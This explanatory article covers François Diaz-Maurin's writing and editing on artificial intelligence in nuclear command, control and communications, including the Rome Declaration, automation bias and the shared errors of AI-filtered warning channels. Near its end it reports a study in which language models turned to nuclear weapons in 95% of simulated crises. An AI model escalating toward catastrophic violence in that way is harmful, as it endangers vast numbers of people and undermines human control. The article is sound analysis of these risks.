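# François Diaz-Maurin's writing and editing on AI in nuclear command and control

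## Who is François Diaz-Maurin, and what is the debate about AI in nuclear command?

François Diaz-Maurin, a former nuclear industry engineer, is editor for nuclear affairs at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Manhattan Project scientists founded the magazine in 1945, and it sets the Doomsday Clock, a regular judgment of how close humanity is to catastrophe. He writes and edits articles on nuclear weapons, including some on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that control them.

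Almost nobody in the published debate wants a machine to decide to launch nuclear weapons. The debate is mostly about software that can filter sensor data, summarize intelligence and rank options before a leader decides. Experts disagree about whether this software makes a mistaken launch more or less likely, and about how much a promise of human control is worth if the human's information comes mainly from it.

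### Career

Diaz-Maurin came to journalism from engineering. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' page *François Diaz-Maurin*, he trained as a civil engineer in Rennes and spent four years as a research engineer in the nuclear industry in Paris and Boston. He worked on the safety design of new reactors and on a plant to turn radioactive waste into glass at Hanford, the site in Washington State that produced plutonium for US weapons. He then took a doctorate in environmental and sustainability sciences in Barcelona in 2013, and from 2017 to 2019 did postdoctoral training at Stanford in nuclear materials, the geochemistry of radioactive elements and nuclear security. Stanford University's profile *François Diaz-Maurin* lists his academic articles, which include work on how to compare strategies for managing spent fuel. His listed training does not include machine learning or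 military command systems.

The biography gives no dates for his time at the Bulletin, but bylines and newsletters give approximate ones. He was writing for the magazine by June 6, 2022, when D'Agostino and Diaz-Maurin (2022), in *Will Putin go nuclear?*, collected public statements on whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called him associate editor in its review of that year, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still did in a January 12 newsletter announcing his opinion piece on Venezuela. (In a November 2025 newsletter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) had called him "nuclear affairs editor", which probably described his beat.) A newer copy of his Stanford profile, CISAC's *François Diaz-Maurin*, has the current title and lists an article from March 2026. He therefore most likely joined in the first half of 2022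 or earlier and was promoted during 2026.

### From sensor signal to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes it from nuclear command and control, or NC2, which in US doctrine is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3 is the means of exercising that authority. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Many other military networks feed into these systems but are not part of them.

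The most hurried use of the system would be a US response to missiles already in flight. A land-based missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may need half that or less. In outline, five things have to happen in this time:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, within about a minute of launch.
2. Warning crews check the signal and issue an alert. They look for confirmation from radar, a different kind of sensor that fails in different ways. The US military calls this practice dual phenomenology. It takes several minutes, because radar cannot see a missile until it rises above the horizon.
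3. Officers connect the president to senior military commanders and civilian advisers in an emergency conference. They describe the attack and present response options that planners prepared long before.
4. The president decides. Under what specialists call sole authority, the president can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. Advisers can object but have no veto.
5. The president proves his or her identity with a code, and a command center sends a short encrypted order to missile, submarine and bomber crews, who check that it is authentic and carry it out.

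Public estimates usually put the president's time for the fourth step at less than ten minutes. The time is short because of launch on warning, the option of firing land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. The president could also respond later with submarines at sea, which would survive a first strike. Shanahan says launch on warning may leave "mere minutes", while in other crises leaders may have days or weeks. Arguments about AI and speed apply mainly to launch-on-warning crises, while arguments about AI and intelligence apply to both kinds.

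### Where AI could enter

Automation has gone furthest in early warning, which comprises the satellites and radars that watch for an attack and the analysis that turns their signals into an alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. By its account, the United States already uses "classic AI", software that follows rules written by programmers, to combine warning data from several command centers. Machine learning, which finds its own patterns in data, is newer. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile, so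 that operators can discard false tracks. Other proposed tools would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor from its readings.

The second step, the alert, is harder to automate well. Agahi points out that detecting a launch is different from recognizing an attack. A launch could be a test, and telling a test from an attack takes political and military context that the software may lack.

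At the conference stage, AI could summarize the situation, predict what the adversary will do next or recommend a response. In this role, called decision support, a person formally decides, but software shapes what that person knows and which choices look reasonable. AI can also influence decisions long before a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a second meeting with more than 60 participants, lists drafting war plans and targeting procedures among the possible uses of AI. In the fourth step, a president could then be choosing among options that a model helped write months earlier.

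For the last step, the same report describes uses ranging from keeping messages moving when links fail to automated launch, in which software issues the order itself once certain conditions hold. Automated launch removes the fourth step, while decision support keeps it but may change its outcome. Shanahan calls automated launch one of the gravest risks but "relatively easy to proscribe", and worries more about AI shaping intelligence without decision-makers knowing.

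Specialists at both meetings worried little about uses such as predictive maintenance and much more about decision support. Participants in 2025 placed early warning among the low-stakes uses, with rule-based software in mind. Yet they also agreed that AI output is less concerning when there is no time pressure and a human can check it, and a missile alert always involves time pressure. Participants in 2026 noted that using AI to combine early-warning data might increase the risk of accidental error. The 2026 view seems better, at least for machine learning, because a false alarm sets the rest of the process in motion.

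The standard case in this debate comes from the Soviet Union. On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right, as the system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile engines.

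People usually cite Petrov as an argument for human judgment, and it's a good one, because his best reason was an idea about how wars start, which no sensor had supplied. But he could not be sure at the time, and another officer might have passed the warning on. The case also gives some support to the other side, because better software might have recognized the reflections and raised no alarm, which is the benefit Agahi hopes for from AI. Critics would worry about a future officer who sees a confident assessment on the screen and accepts it without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

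### Official positions in late 2026

On November 16, 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is how officials usually state the "human in the loop" rule, which requires a person to make or approve a decision. The statement does not bind either country, define control, or provide a means of verification.

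It is also narrower than an earlier commitment. Shanahan cites a 2022 United Nations working paper in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover early warning and intelligence as well as the decision itself, although the paper did not mention AI. The US State Department put similar wording into a draft of its later declaration on military AI, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. With China's statement, Russia is the only one of the five major nuclear powers that has not promised that humans will decide. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop saw no agreement on what the promise requires in practice.

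US policy combines this promise with a push to adopt AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to human authority. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an "AI-First" strategy to speed up the use of AI across the military. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In November, Agahi still described US early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data.

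How much AI is already in NC3 depends partly on what counts as AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into NC3. Three months earlier, the Federation had reported that AI was already in parts of it, mainly early warning and signal processing. The two statements are compatible if Shanahan meant modern machine learning and excluded older rule-based software, though he doesn't make that distinction. Workshop participants thought much of the US system was too outdated to run new AI soon, and they saw this as a chance to set rules first.

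The rules for AI in NC3 seem to be late. The participants knew of no US guidance for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, or for comparing AI with other ways of giving a president more time. More than a year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) reported that the safety and security frameworks were still missing. The organization wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are periodic independent checks for ways nuclear weapons could be used accidentally or without authorization. It objects to relying on human control alone because a leader may have no practical choice but to trust AI-generated assessments when events move too fast to check them.

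### Telling what he wrote from what he edited

Diaz-Maurin's name appears on Bulletin pages in more than one role, so readers can easily credit him with other people's arguments. Each article's byline lists its authors, while a separate metadata field lists its editor. For example, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) was written by Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies "psychic numbing" (the way feeling fails to grow with the number of lives at stake), and Herbert Lin, a member of the board that sets the Doomsday Clock. The editor field lists Diaz-Maurin, but the data that websites use to build link previews contains "Written by" followed by his name. A reader who meets the article on social media, or a program that collects such data, may therefore take him for the author.

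The same thing happens with *Climate change exacerbates nuclear risks in the Arctic* (Gryazin and Marinova, 2026), which is not about AI. It also happens at other organizations. For example, the preview of Agahi's article names Anna Schumann instead. The publishing software probably fills in the name of whoever posted the page. Either way, the byline shows who wrote the article.

The editor field on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' website lists Diaz-Maurin even on *Etienne Marcuz*, a contributor's biography, which suggests that it marks whoever handled a page. It doesn't show who commissioned an article or how heavily he edited it. Nor does it show whether he agrees with the article, because editors often publish arguments they would not make themselves.

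Diaz-Maurin is sometimes both author and editor of an article. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports on the Rome Declaration, a statement on AI and nuclear weapons that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed that July. Diaz-Maurin shares the byline with Mecklin and is also listed as the editor. The article counts as his writing, though nothing shows which of them wrote which sentences.

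A signed article is good evidence of what Diaz-Maurin was willing to say in public, but weaker evidence that he chose the subject. In October 2022, for example, the Bulletin published "Nowhere to Hide", an account under Diaz-Maurin's name of how a nuclear war would kill people, which drew about half a million views within days. In a newsletter the following April, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) credited the idea to John Mecklin, then editor-in-chief, and his team. An article Diaz-Maurin only edited shows that he worked on it. A Bulletin article with no known link to him may reflect the magazine's interests but is no evidence of his views, so any claim that he shares its argument is an inference.

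## What has Diaz-Maurin himself written about AI and nuclear weapons?

Diaz-Maurin's known writing on AI and nuclear weapons consists of one article, written with John Mecklin in July 2026, and a social media comment from November 2025. The article mostly reports other people's decisions, so the comment, though very short, contains the more original argument. He has written about nuclear weapons for the Bulletin since at least 2022 and may well have touched on AI elsewhere.

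### The article from Rome

Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin published their article on July 17, 2026, the day after Nobel laureates signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome's city hall. The signing ended a three-day, mostly private assembly at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counted more than 200 participants, including nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

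The article begins with its authors' view that in a future nuclear crisis, the speed of AI "may leave little room for human judgment or decision-making". They add that AI could also make such a crisis more likely by strengthening cyberattacks and producing disinformation almost instantly. These dangers need different remedies, because a state that kept AI out of its nuclear command system entirely could still face a crisis that began with a forged video or an attack on its power grid.

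According to the article's summary on the Bulletin's website, the assembly warned that an "AI-nuke nexus" is "rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions". This is stronger than the article's opening, which says only what AI "may" do. Diaz-Maurin probably wrote or approved the line, since he is listed as the editor of the article, which he wrote with Mecklin. The line paraphrases the assembly and gives no evidence about any particular warning or command system.

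Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin write sympathetically about the declaration. They call its description of the problem "harrowing" and write that the group "could have real impact". They argue that the Vatican brought together people whom perhaps nobody else could have. They quote Brian Schmidt, who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics, as saying that he might reach a million people while the Pope can reach two billion. The long passage they reproduce from the declaration's preamble stays focused on security because they leave out a sentence predicting that AI will cause mass job losses and sharpen economic competition between nuclear-armed states.

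Mecklin and Diaz-Maurin both had ties to the assembly. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, names Mecklin as moderator of its July 14 panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems. APLN (2026), a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, credits Diaz-Maurin with photographs of a session that day, so he was there too. Mares, in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, lists the Bulletin among the event's co-sponsors. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces the initiative to IPPNW, an international physicians' group, and to an earlier Nobel assembly in Chicago in July 2025.

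The Bulletin's role in Chicago was larger. The University of Chicago names it as one of the organizers, and the Nobel Laureate Assembly's organizing committee includes the Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, and Daniel Holz, chair of the board that sets the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin also hosts both declarations. These ties don't make the article inaccurate, and the passages it quotes match the published declaration, but its praise for the assembly should count for less than an outsider's.

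### What the Rome Declaration demands

The text that the participants adopted, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has six principles:

1. **Disarming the next arms race.** Governments and AI developers should share the benefits of AI and hold back from its most destabilizing uses.
2. **Responsible development.** Developers should publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability when the models depart from them. Nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without the means to monitor and stop it.
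3. **Responsible use.** This principle contains the demands on AI in nuclear operations.
4. **Responsible governance.** Governments, companies and international organizations should make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible, through verification and through evaluations inside and outside the companies.
5. **Responsible leadership.** Young people should get the education and the opportunities to work on nuclear, AI and other catastrophic threats.
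6. **Nuclear disarmament.** States should negotiate the verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time. Meanwhile they should lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning.

The third principle begins with the rule that an automated system should never make "the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The participants call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to preserve "meaningful human control". They want states to prevent malicious uses of AI in cyberattacks on critical nuclear infrastructure. They also say nuclear states must carry out fail-safe reviews, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative also recommends, to make their forces less vulnerable to unauthorized control or manipulation by AI.

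The rule about the final decision mostly repeats what governments have already said. The United States and China affirmed something similar in the Biden-Xi statement of 2024. Even Russia has moved closer to this position. In the notes to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, his speech on Mecklin's panel, Kimball (2026) quotes a May 2026 Russian report that gives people "a decisive role" wherever nuclear weapons are concerned. The rule also doesn't restrict the use of AI in decision support. A president who read only an AI-written recommendation and approved it would still have made the final decision.

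The treaty would go further, but how far depends on the word "reckless", which the declaration does not define. A government could sign and keep adding any AI it considered careful. "Meaningful" has the same problem, and Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* describes the definition of meaningful human control as a recurrent theme of the meeting. Some coverage made the demand sound stricter than it is. Mares, for example, wrote of a treaty "banning artificial intelligence from nuclear launch systems".

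There is a case for the looser wording, because a complete ban would have to say whether it covered the rule-based software that early-warning systems already use, and the nuclear powers would be unlikely to sign it. But a treaty needs to prohibit something that inspectors and officers can recognize. In his speech, Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposed that AI that assists early warning remain physically disconnected from launch authority, and that AI not select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones during a nuclear war. He also wanted states to report regularly to a group of experts on the AI they use. These rules would be easier to apply than a ban on recklessness, though checking another state's software would be much harder than counting its missiles.

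The declaration's most useful demand may be its sixth principle, which doesn't mention AI and asks states to extend decision time and give up launch on warning. If they did, a president would have less need for fast software and more time to question its output. This would help regardless of how AI is defined. It would also require the nuclear powers to change war plans they have kept for decades, and the declaration does not explain how to persuade them.

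Others who followed the assembly were cautious about what a declaration can do. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the text "a useful starting point" and said its practical value depends on governments turning it into rules. A speaker at the assembly from CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, thought the discussion it prompted was more valuable than the declaration itself.

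### How it differs from the Chicago declaration

A year earlier in Chicago, the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) gave AI one paragraph in a declaration mostly about testing, arms control and missile defense. The signers asked states for more dialogue on AI but did not propose a treaty, and Rome went clearly further in this respect.

The Chicago paragraph is in some ways better on human control. The signers wrote that because AI is fallible, nuclear-armed states should ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command and control. They also asked for more time to determine whether incoming information is reliable and whether using force is prudent. That request directly addresses the problem AI creates, which is that a leader may have to act on an unchecked assessment. The Rome text also asks for more time, but only in a list of disarmament measures.

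The Chicago signers then observed that humans are fallible too, and called for a "two-person rule" requiring at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. For the United States, this could mean ending the president's sole authority. The Rome Declaration has no such clause and gives no reason for omitting it.

How much was lost depends on what the rule would have meant. US advisers already join the president's emergency conference, so they are arguably "involved" in the decision. The rule would change something only if the second person could refuse, and the Chicago signers did not specify that. A veto would protect against an impulsive president, but defenders of sole authority would object that it could delay a response when minutes matter, or prevent one if the second person could not be reached.

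### His comment on Keating's article

Diaz-Maurin's other known statement is a comment he posted on the social network Bluesky on November 20, 2025, in response to an article about AI and nuclear weapons by Joshua Keating, a senior correspondent at Vox. He argued that in a fast, intense war, officers would have no data free of AI input to check an AI system's output against.

Keating explained his own argument at length the following July, on the Lawfare podcast (Anderson, Keating and Patja's *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (2026)). He accepted that commanders sincerely want to keep a human in the loop, but asked what this means "if the human is getting all their information from AI". He understood the software's appeal, since a president would have very little time and AI can find threats and list options faster than a staff can. But AI developers cannot always explain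 why a model gave a particular answer. There is also little evidence to train a model on, because no war has been fought with nuclear weapons on both sides, so a model has to rely largely on theory and exercises.

Keating's main historical evidence was a series of false alarms in which people hesitated. Besides Petrov, he mentioned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was told one night that Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski waited a few minutes and decided not to wake Carter, and the alarm turned out to be false. Keating granted that today's software is better than the systems of that time, but he worried that people may also trust it more and so be less likely to hesitate.

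Keating was describing automation bias, which training might reduce by teaching officers to doubt the screen. Diaz-Maurin described a different and in one way worse problem, in which an officer already doubts the screen but has nothing else to look at. Resolving the Cold War alarms took more than hesitation. On November 9, 1979, computers at the US-Canadian air defense headquarters in Colorado showed data from a training exercise as a real attack. Officers there bypassed the computers by checking with the satellite and radar sites, and found within minutes that no sensor had detected a missile.

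His claim was about a war. It would be too strong as a description of the present, since human operators still interpret US early-warning data, as Agahi reported, but the trend is in the direction he feared. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast data streams. The raw signals would presumably still exist somewhere, but in a fast war there might be too many for anyone to read without software. The officer on duty would then be in much the same position as if the signals were unavailable.

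Data free of AI can also be wrong. Keating made this point about the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran. He thought it mattered less whether AI had helped choose the target than the apparent use of outdated information that marked the school as a military site. An independent check is valuable because it is likely to fail at different times from the system it checks, even if it fails just as often.

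### Why an independent check matters so much

A simple calculation illustrates the size of the effect. The numbers are invented and are neither Diaz-Maurin's nor estimates of any real system.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack at a given moment is one in a million. A warning channel, such as a set of satellites, detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 moments without an attack. Over 100 million moments, there would be 100 real attacks. The channel would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. An officer who sees an alert should therefore put the chance of a real attack at only about 1%, even though the channel is very accurate.

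Dual phenomenology adds a second channel, such as radar, that fails for unrelated reasons. If it is as good as the first, both channels would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, and both would give a false alarm at the same moment only about once. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 99%.

Finally, suppose that one AI system processes the data from both channels and can introduce the same error into each:

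| Alerts received | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two channels, no shared errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two channels, 1% of false alarms shared | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two channels, all false alarms shared | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |

If the AI system causes every false alarm in both channels at once, the second alert adds no information and the figure returns to about 1%. The third row is perhaps more worrying because it is more realistic. If only one false alarm in a hundred comes from a shared error, two matching alerts mean the chance of a real attack is about 50%, but an officer who believed the channels were independent would still be 99% sure.

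AI could make up for this by being more accurate, but in this example a system with fully shared errors would need to produce 10,000 times fewer false alarms to be as convincing as two independent channels. That would also be hard to show, because the record contains no real attacks and errors that rare might not appear in years of testing.

The calculation changes in wartime, which is the case Diaz-Maurin had in mind. If the chance of attack were already one in a thousand, a single alert would raise it to about 91%, and the second channel would matter less. But the officer's higher starting estimate would itself come from intelligence reports. If AI had filtered or summarized those reports too, one error could raise the estimate and then appear to confirm it.

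The obvious remedy is to keep at least one channel from sensor to officer free of AI, and to practice using it, though this would give up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. Kimball's proposal to separate warning software from launch authority would prevent the software from starting a war by itself, but the person in charge would still have no independent way to check its warnings. Similarly, the two-person rule would let a second official stop a president who was panicking or acting rashly, but if both had read the same AI summary, their agreement would be weak evidence that missiles were really coming.

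## How could AI raise the risk of nuclear war if a person still decides?

An independent check helps when a leader's information is wrong, but Slovic and Lin argue that a leader could also start a nuclear war while acting on accurate information, and that AI makes this more likely. Diaz-Maurin edited their article, which the Bulletin published on October 2, 2026. It begins with Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had just left Anthropic, warning that superintelligence might kill everyone within years. Slovic and Lin reply that superintelligence isn't here yet, and that today's AI can cause a nuclear war by adding to the pressure on people who already struggle to grasp what such a war would mean, even if it never launches a weapon, recommends a strike or intends harm.

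The article's summary lists three ways AI could raise the risk: by amplifying "human cognitive blind spots", speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. There is good experimental evidence for the blind spots, but much less for how AI affects them.

### Psychic numbing, and an experiment about Iran

Psychic numbing happens because people often judge how bad something is by how it makes them feel. A person can know that a million deaths is ten times worse than 100,000 yet feel much the same about both. People also have limited attention, so a leader in a crisis may focus on saving troops or stopping an attack, which are easy to picture, and give little weight to famine and the collapse of health care after a nuclear war, which seem vague and distant.

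The article's main evidence is a survey experiment in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 2,957 American adults online and gave them a mock news story about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Participants chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. The researchers varied the number of American troops who would die if the war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention troop deaths. They told about half of the participants that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and the others 2 million.

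The larger death toll made little difference. The strike had the support of 31.6% of those told 100,000 and 27.6% of those told 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone could choose between both strikes and the ground war:

| Strike offered at first | Chose it at first | Chose either strike when offered both | Chose the 100,000-death strike | Chose the 2-million-death strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
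| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

The Bulletin article reports the rise to 40% as if it applied to all participants. It adds that the larger strike made the smaller one look more attractive, even though many participants had rejected it earlier. But the people whose support rose had not been asked about the smaller strike before. Among those who had, support hardly changed, because 39 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike and 36 stopped supporting any bombing.

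Judging by the group that saw the smaller strike first, about four points of the twelve-point rise come from people who would accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million. They could reject the larger strike and then accept the smaller one without being inconsistent. The other eight points look like an effect of comparison, where killing 100,000 people seems moderate after considering killing 2 million. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". This matters in practice because planners give presidents a menu of options, and Slovic and Lin note that the Pentagon is reviewing how to offer "more options" for nuclear use.

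The initially similar support for the two strikes is weaker evidence of numbing than the article suggests. The death toll wouldn't change the answers of the many participants who rejected nuclear weapons on principle, and may not have changed those of the few who wanted to punish Iran. Participants also paid more attention to the death toll when more troops were at risk. With 40,000 American lives at stake, 50% supported the strike that would kill 100,000 people and 35.9% supported the one that would kill 2 million. Numbing therefore probably explains only part of the result.

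The scenario also unfolded slowly, with the United States winning and no missiles on their way, so it is better evidence about the temptation to use a nuclear weapon in a conventional war than about how a president would respond to a warning of attack.

### What AI would add

Nobody in the experiment used AI, so it did not test the link Slovic and Lin draw between numbing and AI. Part of their argument is convincing. Many participants gave little weight to the explicit casualty estimates they had, so giving leaders a more accurate picture, the usual case for AI decision support, would not by itself correct the problem. This doesn't show that AI makes the problem worse. To argue that it does, Slovic and Lin point to the volume and speed of information.

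Warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them, and some will be false or lack context. An overloaded leader has less time to reason and is likely to rely more on instinct. Slovic and Lin argued in a 2020 chapter, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make decisions about nuclear weapons. In their view, these reactions served early humans well and still serve people well, except when the stakes are high.

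The article links to a CNN report from September 2026 as an example of false output. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's account, US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly indicated that it carried components related to nuclear weapons. AI had helped prepare the report, but the misidentification is attributed to an analyst, so it's unclear how much the software contributed to the error. CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Nobody was considering a nuclear strike, but a mistake like this could start a crisis between two nuclear powers.

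Escalation can happen even when AI's reports are accurate. Slovic and Lin imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official suspects that the adversary is preparing for something. Suppose the official responds by raising the alert level of some forces. The adversary's software correctly detects this, and its officers disperse more launchers to protect them. Each side now has more reason to fear an attack. Such spirals are older than AI, but faster detection leaves less time for someone to ask why the launchers first moved.

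Fast detection could also calm a crisis by showing that bombers have stayed on the ground or that launchers have gone back to base. AI would make things worse on balance only if alarming reports influenced leaders more than reassuring ones. That seems likely, given what Slovic and Lin say about attention, but it is the least tested part of their argument. The effect may also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a life cycle in which people first trust a technology too much and later, as it improves, may trust it too little. If so, adding AI would not always increase the risk.

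### Why sole authority makes this worse

People differ widely in how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. In the Iran experiment, participants who held at least five of eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who held one or none. When one person has sole authority, the outcome depends heavily on how willing that person is to strike, and on how tired or angry he or she is that day.

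Requiring two people to agree could make a strike less likely. As a rough calculation, if 32% of people would approve the 100,000-death strike, the chance that two people chosen at random would both approve it is about 10%. The real benefit would be smaller, because presidents choose their own advisers.

The Bulletin article calls for "institutional guardrails" to protect leaders from their worst impulses. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues want no single person to hold the authority to order nuclear use, and they want every list of nuclear options to include genuine non-nuclear ones, with time set aside for dissent. They also warn that advisers could manipulate a leader, consciously or not, through the options they present. Software that drafts or ranks those options could sway a leader in the same way.

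Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente report in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose not to launch when their list of options includes not launching, while most choose some form of retaliation when it doesn't. They propose printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options. This is easy to do and would help with or without AI. Requiring time for dissent is harder because a president facing a launch-on-warning decision has only minutes, so it would work best in slower crises like the one in the experiment.

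### Diaz-Maurin's illustration

Diaz-Maurin's most visible contribution to Slovic and Lin's article is its illustration, which the credit says he made using source images from the White House and the design site Canva. A large blue robotic hand points at a person sitting alone at a desk in an ornate room. The image file's name identifies the person as the president. The picture conveys the pressure on one leader well, but the pointing hand also suggests a machine that gives orders, whereas Slovic and Lin argue that AI could raise the risk without recommending anything.

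The caption repeats Slovic and Lin's three-part thesis in almost the same words as the summary, which has "a firehose of information" where the caption has only "information". Neither has a named author, but as the editor, Diaz-Maurin probably wrote or at least approved both. If so, he is responsible for the short version of the argument that most readers see first.

### Lin's more favorable view of AI

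Lin's own earlier work is more favorable to AI than the Bulletin article. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, complains that most published discussion is negative and covers only a small part of what analysts should be talking about. He proposes five principles:

1. **Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control.** Lin thinks "in the loop" is too weak a standard, because a leader could meet it by approving a fully automated recommendation. He prefers "meaningful human control", even without a firm definition.
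2. **AI has to be judged together with the rest of a country's nuclear posture.** A country without vulnerable land-based missiles would have less reason to launch on warning, so a false alarm from its software would be less dangerous.
3. **International limits on AI in nuclear forces are unlikely.** Satellites can see missile silos, but they can't see what code a computer is running, and even inspectors could be fooled.
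4. **Countries can reduce the risks from their own use of AI.** Lin lists six conditions that make a use safer, such as low stakes and enough time for a person to review the output.
5. **AI can strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.** It could help keep the wrong people away from them.

The third principle puts Lin at odds with the treaty that the Rome Declaration demands. The fifth leads to some of the uses he favors. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as drug misuse or financial trouble, and AI could flag cases for a person to review. It could also help recognize authorized staff, for example by the way they walk. Lin is open to using AI to predict when parts will fail and to plan cruise missile flight paths before a conflict. He is much warier of AI that judges an adversary's intent or recommends a course of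 action, because there may be no clear fact to check its answer against.

In November 2025, Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a Pugwash meeting, applied the six conditions to five functions of nuclear command. He called the result a "strawman", meaning a rough draft for others to criticize:

| Condition that lowers risk | Managing forces | Monitoring threats | Planning | Deciding | Directing forces |
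|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes are fairly low | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses do it too | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| A person has time to review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Facts can show if the output is right | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| The AI can be separated from the system | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Safeguards can limit a failure | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |

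Two of these answers look too generous. Threat monitoring includes missile alerts, which leave minutes at most for review. Planning has low stakes only if the plans have little influence on the eventual decision, which is hard to reconcile with the Iran experiment. Planners might have months to check a software-drafted list of strikes and still not notice that one terrible option made another look merciful.

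Lin also argues that AI would not catch errors like the false alarm of November 1979. He thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the training exercise data for a real attack, because it was made to look like one. That is probably too strong, since software with its own connection to the sensor sites might have found the error as the officers did. But Lin is right that the correction had to come from outside the data on the screen. Diaz-Maurin has a similar worry about officers who have no data free of AI.

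### Singer's objection

In June 2026, four months before Slovic and Lin's article appeared, Peter W. Singer, a bestselling author on national security, published *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay whose title seems to contradict their argument. He criticizes governments and foundations for spending millions of dollars to study how readily AI would use nuclear weapons. His leading example is a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Singer thinks we can learn little about the world from such results, because no government is likely to let a model decide.

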